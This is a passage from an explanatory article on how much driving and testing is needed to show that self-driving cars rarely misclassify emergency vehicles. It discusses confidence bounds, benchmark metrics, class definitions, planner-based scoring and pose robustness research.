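Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *n* × *p* ≈ 3 and the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The table applies it to the invented numbers above.

| Encounters | Test miles, at one encounter per 100,000 | Chance of seeing an error if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound on the error rate if the test is clean |
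|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 million | 10% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 100 million | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 300 million | 95% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1 billion | Over 99.9% | 0.03% |

If the software mislabels no fire engines in a 10-million-mile test, the developer can conclude only that it mislabels fewer than about 3 in 100. That limit is 30 times the true rate. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs 3,000 encounters without an error, which would take 300 million miles of driving.

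The 95 per cent figure means that software with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would complete the test without an error at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that the software is good enough.

Software that meets the target can also fail the test. If its true error rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the target rate, it has a 26 per cent chance of making at least one error in 3,000 encounters. The developer could plan from the start to allow one error, but the test would then need about 4,740 encounters to support the same claim.

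### What counts as an encounter

These results depend heavily on the assumption of one encounter per 100,000 miles, which may be far too low for a city taxi. Cruise counted more than 168,000 interactions with emergency vehicles in the first seven months of 2023. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED, reporting the same statement, put the company's driverless mileage in the city at more than 3 million. Even if Cruise drove all those miles in the same seven months, its cars had an interaction about every 18 miles, over 5,000 times the assumed rate. At one interaction every 18 miles, 3,000 encounters take only 54,000 miles.

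Cruise did not define "interaction", so its count may well include ambulances on the far side of the road and sirens several streets away, which would hardly test whether a car stops for a fire engine across its lane. A developer that counts every emergency vehicle in view will reach 3,000 encounters quickly but learn little about the dangerous cases, while counting only fire engines that block a motorway lane may take hundreds of millions of miles. Either definition is valid, but the measured error rate applies only to the kind of encounter counted.

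Counting frames instead of encounters would make the total grow even faster. At about 50 frames per encounter, as in the motorway example, 60 encounters give 3,000 frames. But those frames show only 60 fire engines, and an error in one frame tends to persist in the next.

Under a formula from survey statistics, *m* frames from one encounter are equivalent to *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent frames, where *r* is the correlation between errors within the encounter. With a correlation of 0.9, 50 frames are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to only 8.5.

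Treating frames as independent also makes long runs of errors look almost impossible. Suppose the detector mislabels fire engines in 10 per cent of frames. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting 50 frames in a row wrong would be 0.1⁵⁰, which is effectively zero. If the frames in each encounter were either all wrong or all right, such a run would happen in one encounter in ten. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, point out that dangerous sequences of errors are much rarer than single errors and so harder to study.

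Encounters are not fully independent either. Several taxis may pass the same fire on the same night. According to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), the city's Engine 3 is the busiest in the US, with about 9,100 calls a year, or 25 a day. A fleet that works near its station will meet that engine repeatedly, so 3,000 encounters could involve fairly few emergency vehicles.

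Whether a detector makes an error depends mostly on what the car encounters, because a detector that receives exactly the same image twice will normally produce the same output. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may therefore mean that one fire engine in 1,000 looks or is positioned in a way that the software nearly always gets wrong. That share could be higher in a city with different fire engines. Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area account for 89 per cent of the driverless miles that Waymo reports. Waymo (2026) has announced that it is preparing a service in Madrid, but a clean record in Phoenix is weak evidence that the software will recognise Spanish fire engines.

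### Why an update weakens the evidence

The rule of three assumes that the software stays the same throughout the test. Retraining a network can change any of its parameters, and a network that improves on average can still get worse at something rare. Strictly, the count of error-free encounters therefore restarts at zero after each retraining.

At the assumed exposure rate, a fleet that drives 5 million miles a week and gets a new software version every six weeks would collect 300 encounters per version. Even if a version misclassified none of them, the upper bound on its misclassification rate would be no lower than 1 per cent, however many years the fleet drove.

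Cruise's count of 168,000 interactions, for example, ended in July 2023. By October, the company had announced changes to siren detection, scene recognition and the prediction of fire engines' paths. These changes probably improved the software, but the earlier interactions only show how it performed without them.

A developer can still use old encounters to test new software by replaying the recordings through it and checking the labels. This evidence is weaker if the developer also trained the new version on those recordings, because the network may have learned to recognize those particular fire engines without getting better at recognizing others.

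### The RAND calculation and today's mileage

The best-known calculation of this kind covers crashes of every sort. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, the US had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. For a fleet with no failures, the report uses the exact equation behind the rule of three, and dividing 3 by the death rate gives its figure of 275 million miles.

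| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The bottom row also requires a fleet that really is 20 per cent safer to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. If the fleet is only 5 per cent safer, the figure for deaths rises to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. They concluded that developers cannot show a fleet is safe before release just by driving it, and that a fleet's performance gets harder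 to measure as it improves, because failures become rarer.

Fleets have since grown much larger than the report assumed. When it appeared, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. At 4 million miles a week, driving 275 million miles now takes about 16 months.

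That is enough for firm conclusions about injuries, especially since Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes, a much larger difference than 20 per cent. It is not enough for firm conclusions about deaths, because 8.8 billion miles would still take over 40 years at the present rate. Waymo also drove its miles after releasing the service, many of them with passengers, and the software changed along the way, so Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release still holds.

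At the assumed exposure rate, 271.3 million miles would include about 2,700 encounters with fire engines. That is slightly too few to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, even if the software had made no errors in them and had never changed.

### Using evidence from before the test

The rule of three doesn't account for what the developer knew before testing. Bayesian methods combine this knowledge, called a prior, with the test results. They are usually difficult to apply because a prior assigns a probability to every possible error rate, and hardly anyone can justify all those probabilities.

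In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor has to commit to only one statement, for instance 90 per cent confidence that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The calculation then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable result.

Suppose the target is again an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior places the 90 per cent at exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate that the statement covers. It places the other 10 per cent just above 1 in 1,000, where the software misses the target but has the best chance of passing the test anyway. After *n* clean encounters, the probability that the software meets the target is at least

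0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95 per cent after about 830 clean encounters, or 83 million miles at the assumed exposure rate, instead of 300 million. (The 95 per cent here really is a probability that the software is good enough, given the prior, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

The saving depends heavily on the prior. If the assessor starts with 50 per cent confidence instead of 90, the test needs about 3,270 encounters, more than under the rule of three. If the assessor is 90 per cent confident only that the software meets the 1-in-1,000 target, encounters without a misclassification don't raise that confidence in the least favourable case. In that case, the true misclassification rate is either just below the target or just above it, and no test of reasonable length could tell which. So the earlier evidence has to support a clearly stronger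 claim than the one the developer wants to prove.

The method suits software updates because the old version's record can support a prior for the new version, if the developer can argue that the update made nothing worse. But someone has to justify the 90 per cent figure. An assessor who bases it on a detector's good average scores, from data with very few fire engines, will shorten the test without good reason.

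### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng argue that the essential problem is the extreme rarity of dangerous events in an environment with a vast number of variables, such as weather, road layout and the behaviour of other road users. Most data therefore contain almost no information about those events, which Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. People in the industry often describe the problem as a long tail, meaning the many kinds of object and situation that are each rare but together common. Liu and Feng object that this phrase is popular but seldom defined, and that the shape of the distribution is not the essential problem.

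During training, a network learns in small steps. At each step, the training procedure takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the network's settings, and averages the results. If one example in a million shows a fire engine standing diagonally across a lane, almost no batch contains one.

Liu and Feng divide the examples into normal and critical ones, and assume that the normal examples cancel out on average and contribute only noise. They compare the ordinary average with one that counts every normal example as zero. Both point in the right direction on average. But if critical examples also produce changes about as large as normal ones do, the variance of the ordinary average is at least 1/*q* times that of the other, where *q* is the share of critical examples. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large.

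Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential, but it is less steep than that suggests because they define rarity as a logarithm. One in a million has a rarity of 6, and one in ten million has a rarity of 7. Examples that are ten times rarer make the variance at least ten times larger.

The assumption about normal examples also fits a detector less naturally than it fits Liu and Feng's own application, training simulated road users to behave dangerously. Ordinary pictures of trucks and bridges do teach a detector something, particularly early in training. Liu and Feng write that the assumption keeps the theory simple and need not hold exactly. Their argument seems most convincing for a detector that already handles ordinary traffic well, since more ordinary examples then change it little.

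Liu and Feng also note that existing techniques for training on unbalanced data usually cope with up to about 1,000 normal examples for each rare one, while in safety-critical perception the ratio often exceeds a million to one. In a 2022 version of the paper, they argue that the critical data must include near misses as well as crashes, because a system has to learn from both the dangerous situations it handled successfully and those it did not.

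The curse of rarity shows that rarity is a problem even without a long tail. If a fire engine across the lane were the only unusual thing a car could meet, the developer would still need 3,000 clean encounters. With a long tail, the developer needs many more. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of encounter, all equally common. Each kind then turns up once per 100 million miles, so 300 million miles contain about three examples of each. After three clean encounters, the upper bound on the error rate for that kind is 63 per cent. The software could fail in most encounters of one kind and still pass, and the test may miss some kinds altogether.

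Encounters with emergency vehicles are only one kind of rare driving situation. Transport Topics (2026) reported in July that Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. It also reported that the cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

### Are emergency scenes "edge cases"?

On 8 July 2026, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, sent developers of driverless cars a letter warning about interference with emergency services. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. In one case covered by Axios' *Feds to Waymo no more excuses* (2026), a Waymo taxi picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin blocked an ambulance. Morrison wrote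 that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the problem a "functional insufficiency", a term safety engineers use when nothing has broken but the design is inadequate for the situation.

The evidence supports this as a statement about exposure in cities. Engine 3 alone answers 25 calls a day, and Cruise's cars apparently interacted with an emergency vehicle at least once every 18 miles. NHTSA's own language has been less consistent. The agenda for its public meeting in March includes remote operators' role in managing "the long-tail problem" (NHTSA, 2026).

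The letter gives no number of incidents, encounters or miles, so nobody can use it to calculate an error rate or conclude that failures are common once a car meets an emergency vehicle. Older figures from San Francisco allow a rough estimate. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* counted about 60 fire department reports over more than 4 million miles driven by Cruise and Waymo in 2023, or fewer than one per 60,000 miles. If both companies' cars interacted with emergency vehicles as often as Cruise's did, they had more than 220,000 interactions over those miles, and roughly one in 3,700 led to a report. The actual rate of incidents was probably higher, because firefighters may not have reported every one, and the city complained that neither company disclosed its own counts.

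When Cruise wrote in October 2023 that "incidents are rare," it could be right per encounter even though San Francisco's firefighters were filing more than one report a week. At the same rate per mile, a fleet the size of Waymo's today would produce about 60 reports a week. The rate may well have fallen since 2023, but as a fleet grows, a failure that is rare per encounter can become a regular nuisance even if the software gets no worse.

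Morrison does not mention training data, but the argument implies that developers can hardly blame misclassifications on a general shortage of examples. If cars meet emergency scenes every day, developers can record them every day. They might still lack particular examples, such as a fire engine half hidden by smoke.

So the letter does not rule out an error like the "bridge" label, which could still be very rare even when encounters are frequent. Many of the letter's complaints may not involve perception at all, since a car can recognise an ambulance and still block it. If Morrison is right about exposure, however, developers have less excuse for not knowing their error rates. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week, with an interaction every 18 miles, would have 3,000 interactions in a little over two hours. Checking how the software labelled each vehicle and picking out the encounters in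 which the label mattered would take longer.

No developer appears to have publicly disputed Morrison's claim. Waymo declined to comment, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses*. Waymo (2024) had earlier announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD found its first-responder programme consistent with industry standards. The announcement also listed advanced detection of emergency vehicles and sirens among the capabilities Waymo had developed. This kind of assessment can show that a company has sensible procedures, but it does not measure how often the cars misclassify an emergency vehicle.

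As of mid-July, NHTSA had not opened an investigation into the pattern it described. It had told developers to expect meetings by the end of the month, but it does not appear to have published any results from them. On 30 July, two weeks after Zoox's recall over smoke, it announced a package of measures mainly intended to speed up deployment. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the package allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 taxis a year for two years. The package also includes work on a national performance standard and the first new federal guidance since 2017, whose topics include interactions with emergency responders.

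Fischer points out that the July letter is not a binding rule and sets no performance standard. A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin of California would go further. It would let emergency services keep driverless cars out of an area for up to 72 hours, with companies required to comply within two minutes, which would directly reduce exposure. It would also give NHTSA two years to write minimum standards for how the cars must support emergency responders. If those standards include an error rate, they will also need to define an encounter, because 3,000 encounters could take 54,000 or 300 million miles of driving, depending on the definition.

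## Why standard test scores hide the error

A developer has a detector's validation score long before its cars have driven enough miles to count encounters with emergency vehicles. A score of 99.9 per cent is evidence of safety only under four conditions, none of which the main public benchmarks fully meet. The class list must separate fire engines from other trucks, and the validation set must contain enough fire engines. The score must count dangerous errors more heavily than harmless ones, and the test images must resemble what the car will see on the road.

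### Ten errors in a million objects

Suppose a validation set holds 1,000,000 labelled objects, of which 50,000 are trucks, and 200 of those trucks are fire engines. The detector labels ten of the fire engines "bridge". Those ten errors affect 0.001% of all objects, 0.02% of trucks and 5% of fire engines, so how far the score falls depends on which objects the developer counts.

| Score | Objects counted | Fall caused by the ten errors |
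|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all objects | 1,000,000 | 0.001 percentage points |
| Recall for trucks, including fire engines | 50,000 | 0.02 points |
| Recall for fire engines | 200 | 5 points |

Only the last row would cause concern. It gives an error rate of 5 per cent, though with 200 examples the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 9 per cent. Even this score could miss a rarer error. At the rate of 1 in 1,000 assumed earlier, a test on 200 fire engines would find no errors 82 per cent of the time.

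Mean average precision gives every class the same weight, however few objects it contains. If "fire engine" is one of 11 classes, the ten errors lower the mean by nearly half a point. If fire engines are instead counted under "truck", one of ten classes, the mean falls by only about 0.002 points. *GA-EIRFS* (Ahmed, Álvarez Casado and colleagues, 2026) reports means of 55.2 and 55.4 for the same detector trained twice on the same data, with only the random seed changed. That chance difference is about a hundred times the 0.002-point drop.

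The choice of average also affects real results. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained to classify traffic signs in images from 14 European countries. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95.4 per cent when all the signs were pooled but 78.5 per cent when averaged over classes. Its accuracy was 93.4 per cent on the ten most common classes and 65.4 per cent on the ten least common. These figures exclude the rarest classes, those with fewer than ten signs in the validation set.

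Averaging over classes protects a rare object only if it has a class of its own, and in public benchmarks fire engines usually don't.

### How public benchmarks treat emergency vehicles

nuScenes is a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, each about 20 seconds long. *nuScenes Revisited* (2025), a retrospective by its makers, describes it as one of the most widely used datasets in the field. Its annotators used 23 labels, including "ambulance" and "police vehicle", but its detection benchmark scores only ten classes. Children, police officers and construction workers all become "pedestrian". Ambulances and police vehicles become nothing, because the benchmark drops them.

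Merging and dropping classes hide errors in different ways. A child merged into the "pedestrian" class still counts towards the score, but ambulances are dropped, so a detector that misses every one loses no points. A detector that finds an ambulance and labels it "truck" may even lose points, because it has drawn a box where the answer key has no object. The same gap can affect training. mmdet3d, a software toolbox for training detectors, converts nuScenes labels using a list that has no entry for either kind of emergency vehicle, so a detector trained with the toolbox's default settings presumably never learns to recognise them.

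The 23 nuScenes labels include none for fire engines or bridges, and annotators presumably marked fire engines as trucks. A detector trained and scored on nuScenes therefore cannot label a fire engine "bridge", and its score doesn't show whether a detector with a longer list of classes would.

The examples are also few. According to *data card nuScenes*, a third-party summary, the nuScenes dataset has 493,322 boxes around cars, 638 around police vehicles and 49 around ambulances. Scale, an annotation company, publishes the same number for cars and lists 88,519 boxes around trucks, but doesn't say how many of those are fire engines. Annotators marked each 20-second scene twice a second, so one ambulance in view for a whole scene produces about 40 boxes. The 49 boxes could therefore show as few as two ambulances.

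Other datasets draw the lines elsewhere:

- Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VERIA*, note that KITTI, an early benchmark, and Waymo's public dataset define only three detection classes: car, pedestrian and cyclist.
- Argoverse's *3D Object Detection* sets out 26 categories and scores detections up to 150 metres away.
- The Zenseact dataset treats "emergency" as a property of a vehicle, not as a class. A detector that labels a fire engine "truck" is then simply right, but a researcher can still pick out the emergency vehicles and score them separately.

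Recording the property separately seems the most useful of these arrangements, because testers can then measure a separate error rate for emergency vehicles without having to train the detector on a class with very few examples.

Research on rare objects often uses the same short list of classes. Ahmed and colleagues set out to improve detection of rare classes, but they scored the ten official nuScenes classes. The rarest of these, the bicycle, has 8,185 labelled examples in the training data. Public benchmarks mainly show what researchers have had a reason to improve, and companies' private tests may be much better. Motional, for instance, has a separate network that marks emergency vehicles, and the company must have some way of scoring it.

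### What happens when researchers score the rare classes

Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) argued in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* that these benchmarks neglect rare classes. They retrained several detectors on 18 nuScenes classes, including "emergency vehicle". CenterPoint, a lidar detector, averaged 76.4 out of 100 on classes with more than 50,000 examples, 43.1 on those with 5,000 to 50,000, and 3.5 on those with fewer than 5,000, which include emergency vehicles.

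Average precision for emergency vehicles depended heavily on the detector's design. CenterPoint originally sorted classes into groups, each with its own output layers. The researchers' first adaptation grouped emergency vehicles with strollers, debris and objects such as bins, and average precision for emergency vehicles was 0.1. It rose to 10.3 when they gave all 18 classes one shared set of layers and let overlapping boxes with different labels coexist. Detectors normally keep only the most confident of several overlapping boxes, and rare classes tend to get lower confidence scores, so the detector would often have kept a "car" box and deleted an "emergency vehicle" box on the same object.

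Emergency vehicles were most often mistaken for cars. This is unsurprising because most of them are police cars, and it is weak evidence about how fire engines are misclassified. Peri and colleagues also counted only confusions within the same broad group (vehicles, pedestrians or movable objects), so their analysis would leave out an ambulance labelled "barrier".

Zenseact's researchers found a similar pattern in 2023. CenterPoint detected cars consistently, but its average precision was below 10 per cent for nearly half the classes they analysed.

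Results have improved since. *SemLT3D* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) used only cameras and trained a detector to match the image features of CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) combined lidar with OWL, an image detector trained on more than 10 billion pairs of images and text. Both used models trained on outside data because the driving data contain so few rare objects. The table gives mean average precision on the 18 nuScenes classes.

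| System | Sensors | All classes | Common | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, retrained by Peri and colleagues | Lidar | 39.2 | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| Best system of Peri and colleagues | Lidar and camera | 43.6 | 77.1 | 49.0 | 9.4 |
| Vo and colleagues, larger network | Camera | 41.1 | 62.1 | 40.6 | 20.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | Lidar and camera | 54.6 | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |

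The camera system has a lower overall score than the best 2022 system, but its score on rare classes is more than twice as high. A developer who chose by overall score would pick the system that is worse at rare objects.

Even the best system scores only about a third as well on rare classes as on common ones. Its results are hard to apply to emergency vehicles because its published class-by-class tables cover ten classes, not including emergency vehicles. If emergency vehicles are spread evenly over the labelled scenes, the 150 validation scenes contain only about 120 boxes around them, possibly from a handful of vehicles. Any score for the class, including the 10.3 from 2022, could change considerably if those scenes included a few more police cars.

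In one scene published by Yang and colleagues, OWL correctly identified an emergency vehicle, while a detector using only lidar labelled it "car". The combined system did not keep OWL's label. The researchers had prompted OWL for emergency vehicles with the phrases "a police vehicle" and "an ambulance", but included no phrase for fire engines.

The system is also far too slow to drive a car. OWL and a second model that estimates distance together take at least 2.4 seconds to process one camera image, and a car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers 70 metres in that time. Yang and colleagues suggest using the system to label recorded data instead.

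A higher average precision doesn't always mean a safer detector. The best 2022 system gained much of its improvement on rare classes by discarding every lidar detection that had no camera detection nearby. This raised the score by removing many false alarms, but a fire engine that the camera misses also disappears from the object list. Tesla's 2016 braking system had the same kind of rule, which required two sensors to agree.

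### Partial credit for near misses

Standard scores cannot distinguish a detector that labels some fire engines "truck" from one that labels the same ones "bridge". If each detector labels 190 of 200 fire engines correctly and mislabels the other ten, both have a recall of 95 per cent.

Hierarchical metrics are designed to separate such cases. Peri and colleagues used the nuScenes class tree, in which "child" and "adult" are kinds of pedestrian, and pedestrians, vehicles and movable objects are kinds of object. They scored each class at three levels of strictness. At the strictest level, a "child" box is right only if it is on a child. The middle level ignores "child" boxes on other pedestrians, counting them neither for nor against the detector. The most lenient level ignores "child" boxes on any other labelled object and penalises only those on no labelled object.

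Comparing scores across the levels shows what kind of mistake a detector makes. Yang and colleagues' system scored 29.8 for children at the strictest level, 59.2 at the middle level and 59.5 at the most lenient. Nearly all the improvement came at the middle level, from ignoring boxes on other pedestrians, so the system often labelled adults as children but seldom made that mistake with anything else.

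This method gives the partial credit to the class of the wrong label. If the detector labels a fire engine "truck", the middle level stops counting that box as a false alarm for trucks, but the fire engine still counts as missed. The score for fire engines is therefore the same whether the wrong label was "truck" or "bridge". The difference appears only in the scores for trucks and bridges, where ten boxes among thousands may be hard to notice.

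The most lenient level has a worse problem, because it would not penalize the "bridge" label either. Peri and colleagues reason that detecting a rare object under the wrong name is better than not detecting it. That is true of a child labelled as an adult, since the car brakes for both, but not of a fire engine labelled "bridge" if the planner ignores bridges.

Scoring errors with a tree that groups objects by type can also misstate how much those errors affect driving. In nuScenes, barriers and vehicles are on different branches, so labelling a parked fire engine "barrier" counts as a serious error, even though a car should stop for either. Labelling an ambulance with its siren on as an ordinary vehicle counts as a minor error, though the car may then fail to give way. Mori and colleagues' hierarchy, which follows traffic law, would score the ambulance error better.

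A developer can instead assign a penalty to each pair of true and wrong labels. If the penalty for labelling a fire engine "truck" is 1 and the penalty for labelling it "bridge" is 100, the first detector's average penalty per fire engine is 10 × 1/200, or 0.05, and the second's is 10 × 100/200, or 5. The second detector now scores 100 times worse, but only because the developer chose that ratio. The right penalty also varies with the situation. Labelling a fire engine "bridge" may do no harm if it is parked in a side street, while labelling it "truck" may do serious harm if it is racing towards a junction.

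### Scoring errors by their effect on the planner

A tester can use the planner to measure how much each error matters. The tester runs it twice on the same scene, once with the true list of objects and once with the detector's list, and scores the difference between the two planned paths. If a fire engine blocks the lane, the label "truck" scores zero because it leaves the path unchanged, while "bridge" scores high. If the fire engine is parked on the far side of a central barrier, neither label changes the path.

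Such a score applies only to the planner that produced it. A new planner can make an old error dangerous even if the detector hasn't changed. A flaw in the planner can also hide flaws in perception. Under Ford's rule of ignoring stationary vehicles at high speed, for example, the planned speed is the same whether the detector labels a parked fire engine correctly or misses it, so the comparison shows no harm. The tester therefore also has to check that the plan made from the true list is safe.

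Selecting test cases by how the car behaved carries a similar risk. *nuReasoning* (2026), a benchmark of unusual driving situations with a category for emergency vehicles, used the AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick clips from driving logs. The model's instructions were to give a clip a lower score if an important object was visible but did not affect what the car did. This sensibly excludes fire engines parked out of the way. But if the driving software was in control and failed to react to a fire engine, the same rule could exclude the failure.

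Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, tested how well ordinary perception scores predict safe driving, using two planners and five situations in a driving simulator. Their search began with perfect perception and removed one vehicle at a time from the object list for the whole run to find which omissions caused a crash. For each of those vehicles, it then found the shortest gap in detection that still caused a crash. Finally, it restored missing detections at random and added small errors in position and direction, keeping a change only if the perception score rose and the car still crashed.

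The nuScenes detection score combines mean average precision with the accuracy of the bounding boxes, and equals 1 for perfect perception. The table shows the errors that the search found when it maximised this score, and every case in the table ended in a crash.

| Situation | Missed detections | Correct detections | Mean position error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 1 | 389 | 6 cm | 0.98 |
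| Turning right into traffic | 27 | 600 | 2 cm | 0.97 |
| Overtaking a stationary vehicle | 22 | 706 | 10 cm | 0.96 |
| Following a car that overtakes a stationary vehicle | 67 | 615 | Under 1 cm | 0.94 |
| Following a car at constant speed | 148 | 327 | 6 cm | 0.81 |

Most of the errors the search found scored better than 99 per cent of a leading detector's results on real nuScenes scenes, so a developer comparing scores would have preferred the output that caused the crash.

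Sadeghi and colleagues had also tuned their system beforehand so that, in each situation, it did not crash in 100 random samples of typical perception errors. By the rule of three, 100 samples without a crash show only that fewer than about 3 per cent of such samples cause one, so the two results are compatible.

The study proves that a high score does not guarantee safe driving, but it does not show that crashes are common when scores are high. When the researchers made small random changes to the errors they had found, the crashes soon disappeared while the scores stayed high. Many of the failures thus depended on a precise combination of errors. The researchers could not calculate the total probability of all such combinations, so they could not tell whether it exceeded a given safety limit.

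All the vehicles were cars, and the search never changed a label. The search's early stage is still relevant to the fire engine, because a planner that ignores bridges treats a fire engine labelled "bridge" as absent. In the right-turn situation, removing one vehicle for a continuous stretch of 70 out of 817 detections caused a crash with a score of 0.95. A wrong label that lasts from frame to frame would leave the same kind of gap.

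### Test data that differ from the road

A validation score measures performance under the conditions in which the data was recorded and labelled. In the nuScenes tests that Peri and Yang and their colleagues used, vehicles count only if they are within 50 metres. A car going 65 miles an hour needs about 60 metres to stop, even if it brakes as hard as Uber's test car could. A detector could therefore get a perfect score without ever detecting a fire engine in time for the car to stop on a motorway.

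Performance at longer range can be far worse. Alibeigi and colleagues measured CenterPoint's mean average precision on the Zenseact data by distance:

| Distance | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| 0 to 50 metres | 33 |
| 50 to 100 metres | 19 |
| 100 to 150 metres | 6 |
| 150 to 250 metres | 1 |

In the running example, the fire engine is 150 metres away when the car has five seconds left. (These scores average over all classes, including small objects, so they probably understate how well the detector finds something as large as a fire engine.)

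The annotated parts of nuScenes also cover a small area, about 5 square kilometres compared with 705 for Zenseact's main image set. The nuScenes validation scenes come from the same two cities as the training scenes, so they do not test the detector in a new city.

The labels in the validation set can also be wrong, and mislabelling a small share of a common class can add many false examples to a rare one. Suppose annotators mark one ordinary truck in every 1,000 as a fire engine. In the example with 50,000 trucks, this adds about 50 false fire engines to the 200 real ones. A perfect detector would label those 50 "truck" and appear to have a recall of only 80 per cent. If another detector labelled ten real fire engines "bridge", those ten would be among about 60 apparent mistakes. An engineer who found that most of the 60 were labelling errors might dismiss the rest.

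Wrong labels do more damage when the detector makes the same mistake. If a company uses a network to draft its labels, and reviewers accept a draft label of "bridge" for a fire engine, a detector that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. Yang and colleagues propose using their system to label recorded data, but in a scene they published, it lost the correct label of an emergency vehicle. Zenseact's annotators labelled objects by hand and checked the results, but Alibeigi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their three-dimensional labels declines at long distances.

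Because this class is so small, people could review the 200 fire engines, and every other object that the annotators or the detector called a fire engine, in a few hours. They would find any fire engine that only one of the two had mislabeled, but not one that both had called a bridge. To find those, they would have to look through the bridges as well.

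## How pose and flashing lights defeat recognition

Even with perfect labels, a validation set tests only the conditions that its images contain. A network trained on photographs of fire engines learns the colours, outlines and details that separate them from the other classes in those photographs. If every fire engine in the training set stands upright in daylight, the network learns little about how to recognise one lying on its side, or one whose flashing lights flood the camera at night. The validation images usually come from the same collection and lack the same conditions. The network can therefore label thousands of them correctly without testers learning how it handles an overturned fire engine or flashing lights at night.

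### Three million random views of a fire engine

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiment that produced the bobsled and parachute labels Adobe Research described. The researchers bought about 100 three-dimensional computer models of objects and kept the best 30, including a fire engine, an ambulance and a police van. They made images of each model and gave them to Inception-v3, a Google network that sorts a whole image into one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

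The researchers first checked that the 3D models looked realistic enough. With the objects upright, turned in steps of 30 degrees and placed at three distances, Inception-v3 labelled 83 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 77 per cent of ImageNet's own photographs. They then turned each object to random angles about all three axes and moved it to random positions in the camera's view, making a million images per object in each of three lighting conditions. The median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09 per cent. The network correctly labelled the fire engine in 4.31 per cent of images, the ambulance in 3.64 per cent and the police van in 0.95 per cent.

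The wrong labels varied widely. Together, the 30 objects received 990 of the 1,000 possible labels. Even counting only wrong labels with a confidence above 0.7, the median object received 240 different ones. In one illustration, the network labels a fire engine correctly in an ordinary view, with a confidence of 0.99, but labels it "school bus" and "fireboat" in two unusual poses, each with a confidence of 0.98.

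Wrong labels usually had lower confidence (a typical median of 0.21) than correct ones (0.41). For a typical object, a confidence threshold of 0.5 would remove most wrong labels, but also more than half of the correct ones.

Small changes were often enough to cause an error. The researchers took poses that the network had labelled correctly and changed one setting at a time. For a typical object, a tilt of 8 degrees or a sideways shift of 2 pixels could produce a wrong label.

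The 97 per cent is not an error rate for the road, because traffic hardly ever produces most of these poses, such as a fire engine standing on its bonnet. The fire engine in Culver City stood diagonally but on its wheels, and Inception-v3 correctly classified most objects in views of that kind. Still, unusual poses do occur. The researchers collected 150 internet photographs that the network had mislabelled and reproduced them with their computer models. Where the photograph showed an unusual pose, the network also mislabelled 98.3 per cent of the reproductions, which suggests that the pose caused the error rather than some other feature of the photograph.

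The most likely explanation is that the training images lacked these poses. For a sample of the failures, the researchers searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the same class and found no similar pose. They point out that the collection reflects the views people like to photograph.

AlexNet and ResNet-50, two classifiers trained on the same photographs as Inception-v3, mislabelled over 99 per cent of a sample of images that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence. YOLOv3, a detector trained on a different collection, failed on 75.5 per cent of that sample, compared with 19 per cent of images that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with high confidence. A second camera network may therefore be a poor backup, since it is likely to fail on the same images as the first.

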